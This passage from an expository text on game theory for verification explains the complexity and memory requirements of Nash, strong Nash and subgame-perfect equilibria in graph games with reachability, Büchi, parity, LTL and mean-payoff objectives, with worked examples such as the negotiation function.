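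This reasoning fails for co-Büchi objectives, because visiting fewer vertices can turn a loser into a winner, who then has no reason to leave. If a loser's winning region overlaps with the component, the algorithm could delete either that region or the vertices that make this player lose. In the reduction from satisfiability, these two options correspond to making a variable true or false.

### When nobody can tell who deviated

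If the players move simultaneously, the next vertex may not reveal who deviated. Suppose Players 1 and 2 each have a button at $s$. As long as neither presses, the token stays at $s$, which is what Player 3 wants. If at least one presses, the token moves to $w$, where Player 3 has to send it to Player 1's target $t_1$ or Player 2's target $t_2$. The players see where the token goes but not who pressed.

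Staying at $s$ forever is not an equilibrium outcome in this game. Player 3's strategy determines where the token goes if someone presses at a given time, so either Player 1 or Player 2 gains by pressing then. If Player 3 could see who pressed, they could send the token to the other player's target, and staying at $s$ would be an equilibrium outcome.

*Pure Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Deterministic Games* introduces the suspect game for this situation. It is a turn-based game between Eve, who defends an agreed play, and Adam, who looks for a profitable deviation. A position consists of a vertex and a set of suspects, which at first contains all players. In each round:

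1. Eve proposes a move for every player.
2. Adam chooses the next vertex.
3. If Eve's proposal leads to this vertex, the suspects stay the same. Otherwise, only those suspects remain who could have brought the token there by changing their own move alone.

Eve wins if no player who remains a suspect forever gets more than on the agreed play. The agreed play is the outcome of a Nash equilibrium if and only if Eve can win from every position along it, as long as Adam has followed her proposals so far. In the button game, Adam moves the token from $s$ to $w$, which leaves Players 1 and 2 as suspects. Eve then needs an outcome where neither gets more than on the agreed play. There is none, so Adam wins.

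There are exponentially many sets of suspects, but the suspect game has polynomial size. If $m$ players are suspects after a move, each of them had at least two options at the previous vertex. The transition table there, which is part of the input, therefore has at least $2^m$ entries, at least one for each subset of these suspects. If players move in turn, the only suspect after a deviation is the owner of the previous vertex, and Eve plays for the coalition against that player.

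The complexity of solving the suspect game depends on the objective Eve must meet to defeat several suspects at once. If the suspects have reachability objectives, she must keep the token away from all their targets, which is a single safety objective. If they have Büchi objectives, the token must visit their targets only finitely often, which is a single co-Büchi objective. But if they have parity objectives, Eve has a Streett objective, for which she may need a lot of memory. This makes constrained existence harder for parity games with simultaneous moves than for those in which players move in turn.

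In Ummels and Wojtczak's model, there is no such increase for mean payoff, because players see each other's moves and always know who deviated. However, Ummels and Wojtczak's games with simultaneous moves may have no equilibrium, and deciding whether one exists is NP-complete.

### Goals written in temporal logic

Goals in program verification are often written as formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL). Its main operators are X for "at the next step", F for "eventually" and G for "always". For example, $\mathrm{G}(\textit{request} \to \mathrm{F}\,\textit{grant})$ is true if every request is eventually followed by a grant.

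Rational verification, or equilibrium checking, asks whether a property holds in every Nash equilibrium, or in at least one, of a game whose players have such goals. Brice uses the term for asking whether a system with a fixed strategy enforces the property against all rational responses. Building the system's memory machine into the arena turns this into a question about the equilibria of the other players. A property fails in some equilibrium exactly when some equilibrium has an outcome that satisfies its negation, so both versions are forms of constrained existence.

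With LTL goals, the problem is complete for 2EXPTIME, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in doubly exponential time, roughly $2^{2^n}$ steps. The reason is that a short formula can require a player to remember a lot. Suppose Player 2 names five-digit binary codes, one after another, and eventually asks about one code. Player 1 has to answer whether Player 2 has named it before. The arena needs only about 25 vertices. If $c$ marks the start of a named code and $q$ the start of the question, the correct answer is yes exactly if

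$$\mathrm{F}\Big(c \wedge \bigwedge_{i=1}^{5}\, \bigvee_{b \in \{0,1\}} \big(\mathrm{X}^i b \wedge \mathrm{G}(q \to \mathrm{X}^i b)\big)\Big).$$

This formula requires some named code to match the code in the question in all five digits. There are 32 codes, so there are 4,294,967,295 non-empty sets of codes that Player 2 may have named. If Player 1's machine were in the same state after two different sets, Player 2 could ask about a code that is in only one of them, and Player 1 would give the same answer both times, which would be wrong for one of the sets. The machine therefore needs a different state for each set. With $n$ digits, the formula's length grows like $n^2$, but the number of sets is $2^{2^n}-1$. A deterministic automaton that reads the play and checks the formula also needs this many states, for the same reason.

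We prove the upper bound by constructing these automata explicitly. Every LTL formula has an equivalent deterministic parity automaton with at most doubly exponentially many states. We combine the arena with one such automaton per player, and the resulting arena is still at most doubly exponential in size. The goals are now parity objectives, so each vertex of the larger arena has a single coalition value for each player. An algorithm can then try every list of winners and look for a suitable play as before, in time polynomial in the size of the larger arena.

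For the lower bound, Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1989 that deciding who can win a two-player zero-sum game with an LTL goal is 2EXPTIME-complete. To reduce this problem to one about equilibria, we make Player 2 indifferent to the result and ask whether there is an equilibrium in which Player 1 loses. If Player 1 can force a win, no such equilibrium exists, because Player 1 would switch to a winning strategy. Otherwise, Player 2 has a strategy that beats every strategy of Player 1, and this gives an equilibrium because neither player can gain by switching.

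If the players' goals are given as deterministic automata instead, the input already contains all those states, and constrained existence is only PSPACE-complete, as Bruyère and colleagues prove for preference automata. They also show that the problem remains PSPACE-complete if the bounds on the outcome are an LTL formula, as long as the players' preferences are still automata. A bound on the outcome concerns only one play, so the algorithm can guess how the play continues and check the formula as it goes. But a player's goal has to be tracked against deviations that nobody can predict, which requires a deterministic automaton.

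## What happens when players are limited to positional or bounded memory?

The algorithms in the previous section look for a play and let the players use as much memory as they need to follow it. Extra memory is unwelcome in some applications. Kupferman and Shenwald (2025), in *Positional-Player Games*, mention program repair, where one may want to fix a program by changing its choices without adding memory. One then looks for an equilibrium in positional strategies, or in strategies given by machines with at most $k$ states. This restriction leaves fewer strategy profiles to search, but it can make the problem harder.

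### When the limit makes the problem harder

Take a directed graph with $n$ vertices and $n$ players. Player $i$ owns vertex $i$ and wants the token to visit it infinitely often. Is there a Nash equilibrium in which every player wins?

If everybody wins, nobody has a reason to deviate, so we only need a play that visits every vertex infinitely often. If the players can use memory, such a play exists exactly when the graph is strongly connected, which an algorithm can check in linear time. The condition is necessary because the play contains a path from every vertex to every other. It is sufficient because each player can take the edges leaving their vertex in rotation. If the token visits a vertex infinitely often, it then visits all of that vertex's successors infinitely often, and in a strongly connected graph this covers every vertex. Player $i$ needs one memory state for each edge leaving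 vertex $i$.

If the players use positional strategies, the token always leaves a vertex by the same edge, so the play ends in a cycle that repeats no vertex. Everybody wins only if this cycle contains all $n$ vertices, which makes it a Hamiltonian cycle. Finding one is the NP-complete problem from the first section. Conversely, a Hamiltonian cycle gives a positional equilibrium in which everybody wins. Restricting players to positional strategies therefore turns a problem in P into an NP-complete one.

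For example, in the hub arena, the token can move from $h$ to $b$ or $c$ and must then return to $h$. This arena is strongly connected but has no Hamiltonian cycle. All three players can win if the owner of $h$ has one bit of memory, but without it the owner of $b$ or the owner of $c$ loses.

The problem remains hard when each player has two memory states, or any other fixed number $k$. A player with $k$ states can use at most $k$ of the edges leaving their vertex, so all players can win together exactly when some strongly connected subgraph contains every vertex and has at most $k$ edges leaving each one. For $k=1$, this subgraph is a Hamiltonian cycle.

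We can reduce the problem for $k-1$ to the problem for $k$ by giving every vertex $v$ a companion $v'$ with its own player and only the edges $v \to v'$ and $v' \to v$. The owner of $v$ has to use the edge to $v'$, which leaves $k-1$ edges to original vertices. So the problem is NP-complete for every fixed $k$. If $k$ is at least the largest number of edges leaving any vertex, the limit excludes nothing and the problem is in P.

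The players could also randomize instead of using memory. If the graph is strongly connected and every player picks outgoing edges at random, they all win with probability 1, as in the stationary equilibria of Alluwaym and colleagues.

Three players are enough for hardness with mean-payoff objectives. In a reduction by Ummels and Wojtczak, Player 0 owns all $n$ vertices and gets 1 at each of them. Player 1 gets 1 only at the starting vertex $v_0$, and Player 2 gets 1 everywhere except at $v_0$. Nobody can gain by deviating, because Player 0 always gets 1 and the others have no moves. The bounds require payoffs of at least $1/n$ for Player 1 and $(n-1)/n$ for Player 2.

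A positional strategy that gives Player 1 a positive payoff repeats a cycle through $v_0$. If the cycle has $\ell$ vertices, Player 2 gets $(\ell-1)/\ell$, which meets the bound only if $\ell = n$. So the question is again whether the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle. With unlimited memory, the play only has to spend a proportion $1/n$ of its time at $v_0$, and the linear programs of the previous section decide in polynomial time whether such a play exists. For example, in the hub arena with $v_0 = b$, the play can repeat $b, h, b, h, c, h$, which visits $b$ in two of every six moves.

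### Two meanings of "positional equilibrium"

In both reductions nobody wanted to deviate, so it didn't matter which deviations the players could use. In general it does matter, and "positional equilibrium" can mean two things:

- The players' strategies are positional, and no player can gain by switching to any other strategy, with or without memory.
- The players' strategies are positional, and no player can gain by switching to another positional strategy.

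Every equilibrium in the first sense is also one in the second. The converse also holds for reachability, Büchi, parity and mean-payoff objectives, because when everyone else plays positionally, a deviating player with such an objective faces a one-player game. In that game, following some path to a single cycle and repeating the cycle forever is a best reply.

The two meanings differ for a player who must visit several targets infinitely often. Suppose the hub arena has an added start $s$, with one edge to $h$ and one to a dead end $d$, and a single player owns every vertex. The player wants to visit both $b$ and $c$ infinitely often, but the profile moves from $s$ to $d$ and from $h$ to $b$. Every positional strategy loses, so no positional deviation is profitable. With one bit of memory, however, the player could win by going to $h$ and alternating between $b$ and $c$. The profile is therefore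 an equilibrium only in the second sense.

The first kind of stability is easy to check. In the one-player game that remains for the deviator, we look for a reachable strongly connected component that contains all the deviator's targets. For the second kind, we look for a reachable cycle that contains all the targets and repeats no vertex. If we replace the hub with an arbitrary graph and make all its vertices targets, the profile that goes to $d$ is stable exactly when the graph has no Hamiltonian cycle. Checking the second kind is therefore coNP-hard. It is also in coNP, because a profitable positional deviation is a short certificate that the profile is not stable.

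The problem is already hard with two targets. Steven Fortune, John Hopcroft and James Wyllie proved in 1980 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a directed graph has a path from $s$ to $t$ and a path back that share no other vertices. Together, these paths form a simple cycle through $s$ and $t$, which is what a positional deviator with those targets needs.

### Positional-player games

Kupferman and Shenwald study zero-sum games in which one or both players must play positionally, and their results apply directly to both kinds of equilibrium. Suppose Player 2 wins exactly when Player 1 loses, and we want a positional equilibrium that Player 1 wins. An equilibrium of the first kind exists exactly when Player 1 has a positional strategy that beats every strategy of Player 2. For the second kind, Player 1's strategy only has to beat Player 2's positional strategies.

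This table shows the complexity of deciding whether Player 1 has a winning strategy, depending on which players must play positionally. The class $\Sigma_2^P$ contains the problems whose yes answers have short certificates that a verifier can check in polynomial time with an NP oracle. It includes NP and coNP and lies within PSPACE.

| Player 1's objective | Nobody | Both players | Only Player 1 | Only Player 2 |
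|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of several co-Büchi objectives | P | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | P | coNP-complete |
| Rabin | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
| All of several Büchi objectives | P | NP-complete | NP-complete | P |
| Streett | coNP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Muller, list of colour sets | PSPACE-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | NP-complete | coNP-complete |

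The fourth column corresponds to the first meaning of positional equilibrium, and the third to the second. With a single reachability, safety, Büchi, co-Büchi or parity objective, neither player needs memory, so all four versions of the game have the same winner. Kupferman and Shenwald place parity games in both UP and coUP, and the other games in P. Lu and colleagues' 2026 algorithm for mean-payoff games has since put parity games in P too.

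Limiting players' memory makes the problem easier for Muller objectives, because a positional strategy is short enough to serve as a certificate, while the memory players otherwise need is too large to serve as one. For several Büchi objectives, the limits make the problem harder, for the same reason as in the Hamiltonian-cycle problem.

In the Streett row, limiting Player 2 as well makes no difference, because once Player 1's positional strategy is fixed, Player 2 has a Rabin objective in a one-player game and needs no memory.

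For Rabin objectives, limiting Player 2 does make a difference. Suppose the token goes round forever, and in each round Player 1 sends it through "$x$" or "not $x$" and Player 2 sends it through "$y$" or "not $y$". Player 1's objective comes from the formula

$$(x \wedge y) \vee (x \wedge \neg y).$$

Player 1 wins if, for at least one of the two bracketed clauses, the token visits the negations of the clause's literals only finitely often. Let Player 1 always choose $x$. If Player 2 always chooses $y$, the token never visits a negation of the first clause's literals, and if Player 2 always chooses "not $y$", the same is true of the second clause. Player 1 therefore beats every positional strategy of Player 2. But if Player 2 alternates between $y$ and "not $y$", the token visits the negation of a literal from each clause infinitely often, and Player 2 wins.

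Positional players choose one value for each of their variables and keep it forever. Player 1 then wins exactly if there are values for the $x$ variables that make the formula true for all values of the $y$ variables. Deciding this is a standard $\Sigma_2^P$-complete problem. The objective in the reduction is to satisfy at least one of several co-Büchi objectives, and solving games with such an objective is in P when strategies are unrestricted.

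If both players must play positionally, sometimes neither has a winning strategy. In an example from the same paper, each round Player 1 moves the token from $v_1$ to $u_1$ or $d_1$, and then Player 2 moves it from $v_2$ to $u_2$ or $d_2$. Player 1 wins if the token visits both $\{u_1,u_2\}$ and $\{d_1,d_2\}$ infinitely often. When both play positionally, Player 1 wins if their choices differ, and Player 2 wins if they match. The loser can always win by switching to the other choice, so there is no positional equilibrium in either sense.

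If only one player must play positionally, the other wins this game with one bit of memory. Player 2 wins by copying Player 1's latest choice, and Player 1 wins by doing the opposite of Player 2's latest choice.

Kupferman and Shenwald prove that when only one of the two players must play positionally, one of them always has a winning strategy, provided the objective doesn't depend on any finite beginning of the play. If the positional player has no winning strategy, the other player can win by using memory to learn how the opponent plays. This player lists the opponent's positional strategies, assumes the opponent is using the first one, and plays a reply that beats it. Whenever a move contradicts the assumption, the player goes on to the next strategy on the list that fits the move. The list is finite, so the assumption eventually stops changing. From then on the reply wins, because the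 earlier moves don't affect the outcome.

The argument fails for objectives that depend on the beginning of the play, such as reaching each of several targets at least once, because the player may make an irreversible mistake while learning. In some of these games, neither player has a winning strategy.

The limit can also leave the complexity unchanged. Suppose Player 1's reward depends on which targets are visited at least once, and Player 1 wants it to reach a threshold. This problem is PSPACE-complete without limits and $\Sigma_2^P$-complete if both players or only Player 1 must play positionally. If only Player 2 must, it stays PSPACE-complete. In the hard cases, the token visits each vertex where a player has a choice at most once, so Player 2 would have no use for memory.

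### Guessing a profile with at most $k$ states

Constrained existence for positional equilibria in the first sense is in NP whenever a positional profile can be checked in polynomial time. The certificate is the profile, which consists of one outgoing edge per vertex. The verifier runs the profile-checking algorithm from an earlier section and compares the payoffs with the bounds. For the second sense, checking a profile may be coNP-hard, and the same argument then gives only a $\Sigma_2^P$ upper bound.

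Now suppose the players may use up to $k$ memory states, where $k$ is part of the input. The result depends on how the input gives $k$. In unary, the number $k$ takes $k$ symbols. In binary it takes only about $\log_2 k$ digits, so a short input can allow an enormous machine. It also matters whether the limit applies to one machine shared by all players or to a separate machine for each. For reachability, Büchi, parity and mean-payoff objectives, guessing and checking gives these upper bounds:

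| Limit of $k$ states on | $k$ given in | Size of the certificate | Resources for the check | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one shared machine | unary | polynomial | polynomial time | NP |
| one shared machine | binary | exponential | exponential time | NEXPTIME |
| each player's machine | unary | polynomial | polynomial space | PSPACE |
| each player's machine | binary | exponential | exponential time | NEXPTIME |

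NEXPTIME is the analogue of NP in which certificates can be exponentially long and take exponential time to verify. Ummels and Wojtczak state that the constrained existence problem for mean-payoff games is NP-complete for positional strategies and for deterministic strategies with bounded memory.

In the third row the certificate is short, but verifying it means checking separate machines, which is PSPACE-complete. These upper bounds can sometimes be improved. For example, if every player wants the play to visit their own vertex, the subgraph of edges that the players use is a certificate that a verifier can check in polynomial time, so the problem is in NP even with separate machines.

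Certificates that write out the equilibrium sometimes have to be exponentially large, as in the binary rows. An example is the two-vertex arena with weights $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ on the loops, where the coordinates are the rewards of Players 1 and 2, and a third player who earns nothing owns both vertices. An equilibrium that gives Players 1 and 2 at least $1 - 1/K$ each needs $K$ memory states. For $K = 1{,}000{,}000$, the input is only a few digits longer than for $K = 10$, but the machine has a hundred thousand times as many states.

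For other objectives, very large values of $k$ make no difference. Main showed that $n^2$ states per player are enough to preserve the winners of any equilibrium in a reachability game with $n$ players. So if $k \ge n^2$ and the bounds specify only which players must win or lose, we can drop the limit and solve the ordinary constrained existence problem, which is in NP. If $k < n^2$, writing $k$ in unary makes the input only polynomially longer. The choice between unary and binary therefore does not affect the complexity.

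Limiting the deviators' memory complicates the problem further. Kupferman and Shenwald propose zero-sum games in which Player 1 can use at most $m_1$ memory states and only has to beat opponents that use at most $m_2$. If the input gives both numbers in unary, many of their upper bounds carry over, because an algorithm can guess Player 1's machine and build it into the arena.

Kupferman and Shenwald's NP bound for Streett objectives does not carry over so easily to the case where Player 2 has only $m_2$ states of memory. After the algorithm combines the arena with Player 1's machine, Player 2 has a best reply that is positional in the larger arena. In the original arena, Player 2 may need $m_1$ states to play this reply, to keep track of Player 1's machine. If $m_2 < m_1$, Player 2 may not have enough memory, and Kupferman and Shenwald conjecture that the problem is then harder.

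When some moves are random, limiting players' memory can make an undecidable problem decidable. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Multiplayer Games* (Ummels and Wojtczak, 2011) shows that the constrained existence problem for Nash equilibria is undecidable in general but in NP when players are limited to positional strategies.

### Memory in the environment

In rational synthesis, Player 1 is a system we design, and the other players are the components of its environment, each with its own objective. In the cooperative version, we look for a profile in which Player 1 wins and no environment player can gain by deviating. Player 1 follows the strategy we give it, so its own deviations don't matter.

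Giving a purely hostile environment more memory can only hurt the system. In *Memory Requirements in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Feinstein and Kupferman (2026) study what happens when the environment is not purely hostile. In their bounded version, every environment player has at most $m$ memory states, both for the proposed strategy and for deviations. For $m=1$, this is the second meaning of positional equilibrium, except that Player 1 may still use memory.

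Two of their games use the arena with the start $s$, the dead end $d$ and the hub $h$. Player 2 makes all the choices, and both players care only about what the token visits infinitely often:

| Player 1 wants | Player 2 wants | Player 2 is positional | Player 2 has memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b$ | $c$ or $d$ | no solution | Player 2 alternates between $b$ and $c$, and both win |
| $d$ | both $b$ and $c$ | Player 2 goes to $d$, and Player 1 wins | no solution |

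In the first game, a positional Player 2 who always goes to $b$ loses and would rather go to $d$. Any other positional strategy for Player 2 makes Player 1 lose. With memory, Player 2 can satisfy both players' objectives. In the second game, a positional Player 2 can't win, so has no reason to leave the play that ends at $d$. With one bit of memory, Player 2 gains by going to the hub.

Memory hurts the system in the second game because Player 2's objective requires memory. Feinstein and Kupferman prove that this cannot happen for Büchi and reachability objectives. If a solution exists when the environment players are positional, one also exists when their memory is unlimited.

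For the proof, take a solution with positional environment players and call its outcome $\rho$. Suppose $\rho$ reaches a vertex of some losing player $i$ from which $i$ could win against Player 1 while the rest of the environment keeps its strategies. Player $i$ could then follow $\rho$ to the first such vertex and play a positional winning strategy from there. This deviation would be positional, so the profile would not be a solution, a contradiction. Hence there is no such vertex, and Player 1 can beat any losing player who leaves $\rho$. In the new solution, Player 1 follows $\rho$ and punishes whoever leaves it.

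Player 1 may have to change strategy for this to work, because the old strategy could use memory in a way that a deviator with memory can exploit but a positional deviator cannot. Feinstein and Kupferman give a game in which no solution for an environment with unlimited memory keeps Player 1's old strategy.

### When groups can deviate together

A strong Nash equilibrium is a profile from which no group of players can deviate together so that every member gains. In rational synthesis, only groups of environment players count. More memory for the environment can still help the system, as in the first game in the table. That game has only one environment player, so its strong Nash equilibria are the same as its Nash equilibria. But under strong Nash equilibria, more memory for the environment can also hurt the system when every player has just one Büchi objective.

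To see this, we put a gate $g$ between $s$ and $h$. From $s$, Player 2 can go to $d$ or to $g$. Player 3 owns the gate and can keep the token there or let it through to $h$, where Player 2 chooses between $b$ and $c$ as before. Player 1 wants $d$, Player 2 wants $b$ and Player 3 wants $c$.

Suppose the proposed play goes to $d$, so Players 2 and 3 both lose. Neither can win alone, so they would have to deviate together. If Player 2 is positional, the token visits only one of $b$ and $c$ infinitely often, so one of the two players still loses and the play to $d$ is stable. If Player 2 has one bit of memory, the two can go to the hub together and alternate between $b$ and $c$, and both win. Player 1 wins only if the token goes to $d$, so there is then no solution.

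Group deviations also increase the memory that equilibria need. For deviations by single players, Feinstein and Kupferman construct a $k$-player game similar to the earlier six-vertex game, in which one player has to remember who left the play. In the $k$-player game, a player who leaves can hand the token to any other environment player, so every environment player has to distinguish $k-2$ possible deviators and needs $k-2$ states. This lower bound matches the known upper bound for Büchi objectives up to a constant factor.

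With group deviations, the number of states can be exponential in the number of players. In another game from Feinstein and Kupferman, only Player 1 wins on the proposed play. A deviation would go as follows:

1. Player 2 names a set $A$ of $m$ players from among Players 3 to $k$.
2. The members of $A$ take turns. Each can end the game at Player 1's target or pass the token on.
3. The last member passes the token to some Player $i$, who names a set $B$ of $m$ players.
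4. Player 2 picks a member $j$ of $B$. The game ends with everyone winning except Players 1, $i$ and $j$.

Suppose Player 2 and all of $A$ deviate together, and Player $i$ is not in $A$. If Player $i$ names $B = A$, then $j$ is one of the deviators, and the deviation fails because $j$ gains nothing. If Player $i$ names any other set, Player 2 can pick a $j$ outside $A$, and all the deviators win. In an equilibrium that Player 1 wins, Player $i$ must therefore be able to name every possible $A$ that doesn't contain $i$, which takes at least

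$$\binom{k-3}{m}$$

memory states. With 23 players and $m = 10$, this is 184,756 states for each of Players 3 to 23, compared with 21 states in the game with single deviations.

The memory is large compared with the number of players, but not compared with the arena, which has about 11 million vertices, including several for every possible set $A$. Feinstein and Kupferman also show that $2^{O(k)}$ states per player are always enough for Büchi objectives, since the players mainly have to remember who has deviated.

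Allowing groups to deviate also makes the decision problem harder. With Büchi objectives, deciding whether Player 1 can win in a Nash equilibrium takes polynomial time, but Feinstein and Kupferman prove that the same problem is PSPACE-complete for strong Nash equilibria. They show hardness by a reduction from non-cooperative rational synthesis, which asks whether Player 1 can commit to a strategy that wins in every equilibrium the environment might then reach. For a special class of games, they change only the objectives so that Player 1 has such a strategy in the original game exactly when the new game has a strong Nash equilibrium in which Player 1 wins.

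## Does requiring credible threats change the memory and the complexity?

Requiring credible threats can change both, because players in a subgame-perfect equilibrium must be willing to carry out their threats. With mean-payoff objectives, this requirement can raise the memory an equilibrium needs from eight states to infinitely many, although constrained existence stays NP-complete. With reachability objectives, constrained existence goes from NP-complete to PSPACE-complete.

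### A punishment that hurts the punisher

Suppose Player 1 owns $a$ and decides whether to enter a market that Player 2 dominates. Staying out leads to $x$. Entering leads to $b$, where Player 2 can start a price war, which leads to $y$, or share the market, which leads to $z$. The token stays at $x$, $y$ or $z$ forever and pays the same rewards at every step:

| End | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
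| $x$ (Player 1 stays out) | 1 | 3 |
| $y$ (price war) | 0 | 0 |
| $z$ (shared market) | 2 | 2 |

If Player 1 stays out and Player 2 threatens a price war, neither can gain by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if Player 1 did enter, Player 2 would get 0 from the price war and 2 from sharing the market, so the profile is not subgame-perfect. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, Player 1 enters and Player 2 shares the market.

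Brice's thesis gives an everyday example of a threat that is not credible. Cars take turns at a narrow car-park entrance, and if one drives through out of turn, all the others stop forever. The rule deters everyone, but the other drivers also want to get home, so they would not stay stopped.

Some threats are credible because carrying them out does not hurt the punisher. In the earlier six-vertex game, Player 3 can send the token to either of two ends and loses at both, so they have no reason to avoid punishing. The equilibrium in which Player 3 wins is therefore also subgame-perfect, and it still needs one bit of memory.

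Under the outcome condition for Nash equilibria, the owner of every vertex on the play must get at least their coalition value there. Player 1's coalition value at $a$ is 1, so staying out satisfies this condition. This value is based on the assumption that Player 2 would do anything to hurt Player 1. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the punishers must also play an equilibrium after the deviation, so what they can threaten depends on what each of them could get at that point. That in turn depends on what others could threaten against them.

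### The negotiation function

*Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Mean-payoff Games* (Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard, 2021) resolved this circularity by repeatedly applying a function to a requirement until it stops changing. A requirement $\lambda$ gives each vertex $v$ a number $\lambda(v)$, the lowest payoff that the owner of $v$ will accept from there. A play is $\lambda$-consistent if the owner of every vertex $v$ on it gets at least $\lambda(v)$.

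The first requirement, $\lambda_0$, is $-\infty$ everywhere, so every play is consistent with it. To update a requirement at a vertex $v$ of player $i$, we let all the others join forces against $i$, but only with $\lambda$-rational strategies. These leave $i$, after every history they allow, some way to continue that makes the rest of the play $\lambda$-consistent. In other words, the punishers can always hope for an acceptable payoff if $i$ stops deviating. The new requirement is the most that $i$ can get against the harshest of these strategies:

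$$\mathrm{nego}(\lambda)(v) = \inf_{\sigma_{-i}\ \lambda\text{-rational}}\ \sup_{\sigma_i}\ \mu_i(\text{the outcome of } \sigma_i \text{ and } \sigma_{-i} \text{ from } v).$$

If no $\lambda$-rational strategies exist, the new requirement is $+\infty$. An update never lowers a requirement, because a larger $\lambda$ leaves the punishers fewer strategies.

Here are the updates for the market game:

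| Requirement | At $a$ (Player 1) | At $b$ (Player 2) |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda_0$ | $-\infty$ | $-\infty$ |
| $\lambda_1$ | 1 | 2 |
| $\lambda_2$ | 2 | 2 |
| $\lambda_3$ | 2 | 2 |

The first update does not restrict the punishers, so it gives the coalition values. In the second, Player 2 can no longer threaten a price war, because it would give Player 2 less than the 2 now required at $b$. Player 2 has to share, so Player 1 can get 2 by entering. The third update changes nothing, so $\lambda_2$ is a fixed point.

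A play is the outcome of a subgame-perfect equilibrium exactly when it is consistent with the least fixed point $\lambda^*$. This theorem holds for parity games, mean-payoff games, and any other game where payoffs don't depend on any finite beginning of the play and the infimum in the definition is attained. In the market game, staying out gives Player 1 only 1 and is not consistent with $\lambda^*$, while entering and sharing is consistent.

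To see that every equilibrium outcome passes, take a subgame-perfect equilibrium and let $\lambda(v)$ be the lowest payoff that the owner of $v$ gets in any subgame starting at $v$. After every history, the equilibrium's continuation is $\lambda$-consistent, so the other players' strategies are always $\lambda$-rational. The owner of $v$ cannot gain by deviating in any of these subgames, so the update does not raise $\lambda(v)$, and $\lambda$ is a fixed point. Since $\lambda^* \le \lambda$, the outcome is also $\lambda^*$-consistent.

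Conversely, suppose a play is consistent with $\lambda^*$. If player $i$ leaves it at $v$, the others switch to $\lambda^*$-rational strategies that hold $i$ to $\lambda^*(v)$, which is no more than the play gives $i$. If $i$ later makes a move that allows a harsher punishment, the others switch to that. This happens only finitely often, because finitely many vertices give only finitely many levels of punishment. If another player $j$ abandons the punishment, everyone starts punishing $j$ instead. The abandoned continuation was consistent with $\lambda^*$, so $j$ gains nothing either.

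### Games without a subgame-perfect equilibrium

Subgame-perfect equilibria always exist for the win-or-lose objectives of the first section, but not for mean payoff. Brice's thesis gives an example of a mean-payoff game without one. Player 1 owns vertex $a$ and can move to $b$ or end the game at $c$. Player 2 owns vertex $b$ and can move to $a$ or end the game at $d$. Both players get 1 at $c$ and 2 at $d$. If the token moves between $a$ and $b$ forever, Player 1 gets 0 and Player 2 gets 3.

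If Player 1 is going to end the game at $c$, Player 2 prefers to end it at $d$ first. But if Player 2 is going to end it at $d$, Player 1 prefers to wait. And if Player 1 always waits, Player 2 prefers to go back and forth forever, which makes Player 1 want to leave for $c$. The updates go through the same steps:

| Update | At $a$ | At $b$ | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Each player can end the game. |
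| 2 | 2 | 2 | From $b$, only plays that end at $d$ satisfy both players. |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | Player 1 no longer accepts $c$, so Player 2 can go back and forth forever. |
| 4 | $+\infty$ | $+\infty$ | No play gives Player 1 at least 2 and Player 2 at least 3. |

The least fixed point is infinite at $a$ and $b$, so no subgame-perfect equilibrium starts from either vertex, however much memory the players have. The game still has Nash equilibria. In one, Player 1 moves to $b$, Player 2 moves to $d$, and Player 1 threatens to go to $c$ if the token returns to $a$.

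There are two common ways to relax the definition. An $\varepsilon$-subgame-perfect equilibrium allows deviations that gain at most $\varepsilon$. This game has one only when $\varepsilon \ge 1$. For example, if Player 1 always moves to $b$ and Player 2 always ends the game at $d$, the best deviation is for Player 2 to go back and forth forever, which gains exactly 1. Every mean-payoff game has a smallest $\varepsilon$ for which such equilibria exist. Brice's thesis shows that it is $\mathrm{P^{NP}}$-complete to decide whether a given player gets more than a threshold in every equilibrium for this $\varepsilon$.

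The other relaxation is the weak subgame-perfect equilibrium, which only has to withstand deviations in which a player changes finitely many moves. In the example, "always move to $b$" and "always end at $d$" form such an equilibrium, because Player 2 gains only by returning to $a$ infinitely often. Brice (2026), in *The Weak Negotiation Function*, characterises the outcomes with a simpler update:

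$$\mathrm{wnego}(\lambda)(v) = \max_{v \to w}\ \inf_{\pi}\ \mu_i(v\pi),$$

where $\pi$ runs over the $\lambda$-consistent plays from $w$. The owner $i$ of $v$ makes one move, and the others then choose the worst consistent play for $i$. A single move is enough because any profile that withstands one-move deviations after every history also withstands all finite ones. In the example, the requirements are 1 and 2 after the first update and 2 and 2 after the second, and then stay there.

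Weak subgame-perfect equilibria exist in every game whose payoffs do not depend on any finite prefix of the play. For mean payoff, Brice's new proof gives each vertex a pointer to a best next move and changes a pointer only when its move is no longer best. Following the pointers from any vertex gives a play consistent with the current requirement, so no requirement becomes infinite and an acceptable play still exists at the fixed point.

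A long-standing question is whether every mean-payoff game has an $\varepsilon$-subgame-perfect equilibrium in randomised strategies for every $\varepsilon > 0$. The example does. On each visit to $a$, Player 1 moves to $c$ with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise to $b$. This lowers Player 1's payoff by at most $\varepsilon$, and if Player 2 keeps returning to $a$, the token ends up at $c$ with probability 1. Brice suggests that another variant of the negotiation function might settle the general question.

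### Why a credible threat can need infinite memory

In another game from Brice's thesis, Player 1 owns $a$, Player 2 owns $b$, and each can stay or move to the other vertex. We can take the rewards, Player 1's first, to be $(0,1)$ for staying at $a$, $(1,0)$ for staying at $b$, and $(2,2)$ for moving in either direction. Suppose the agreed play spends three turns at $a$, then three at $b$, and repeats. In each round of six moves, each player earns 2 from staying and 4 from changing vertices, so each averages 1 per move.

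Player 1 might leave $a$ too early, because moving gives a higher payoff than staying. In a Nash equilibrium, Player 2 can threaten to stay at $b$ forever, which holds Player 1 to an average of 1. The follow-and-punish machine for this equilibrium has $6 + 2 = 8$ states. But the threat is not credible, because staying at $b$ forever gives Player 2 nothing, and Player 2 can guarantee an average of 1 by moving to $a$.

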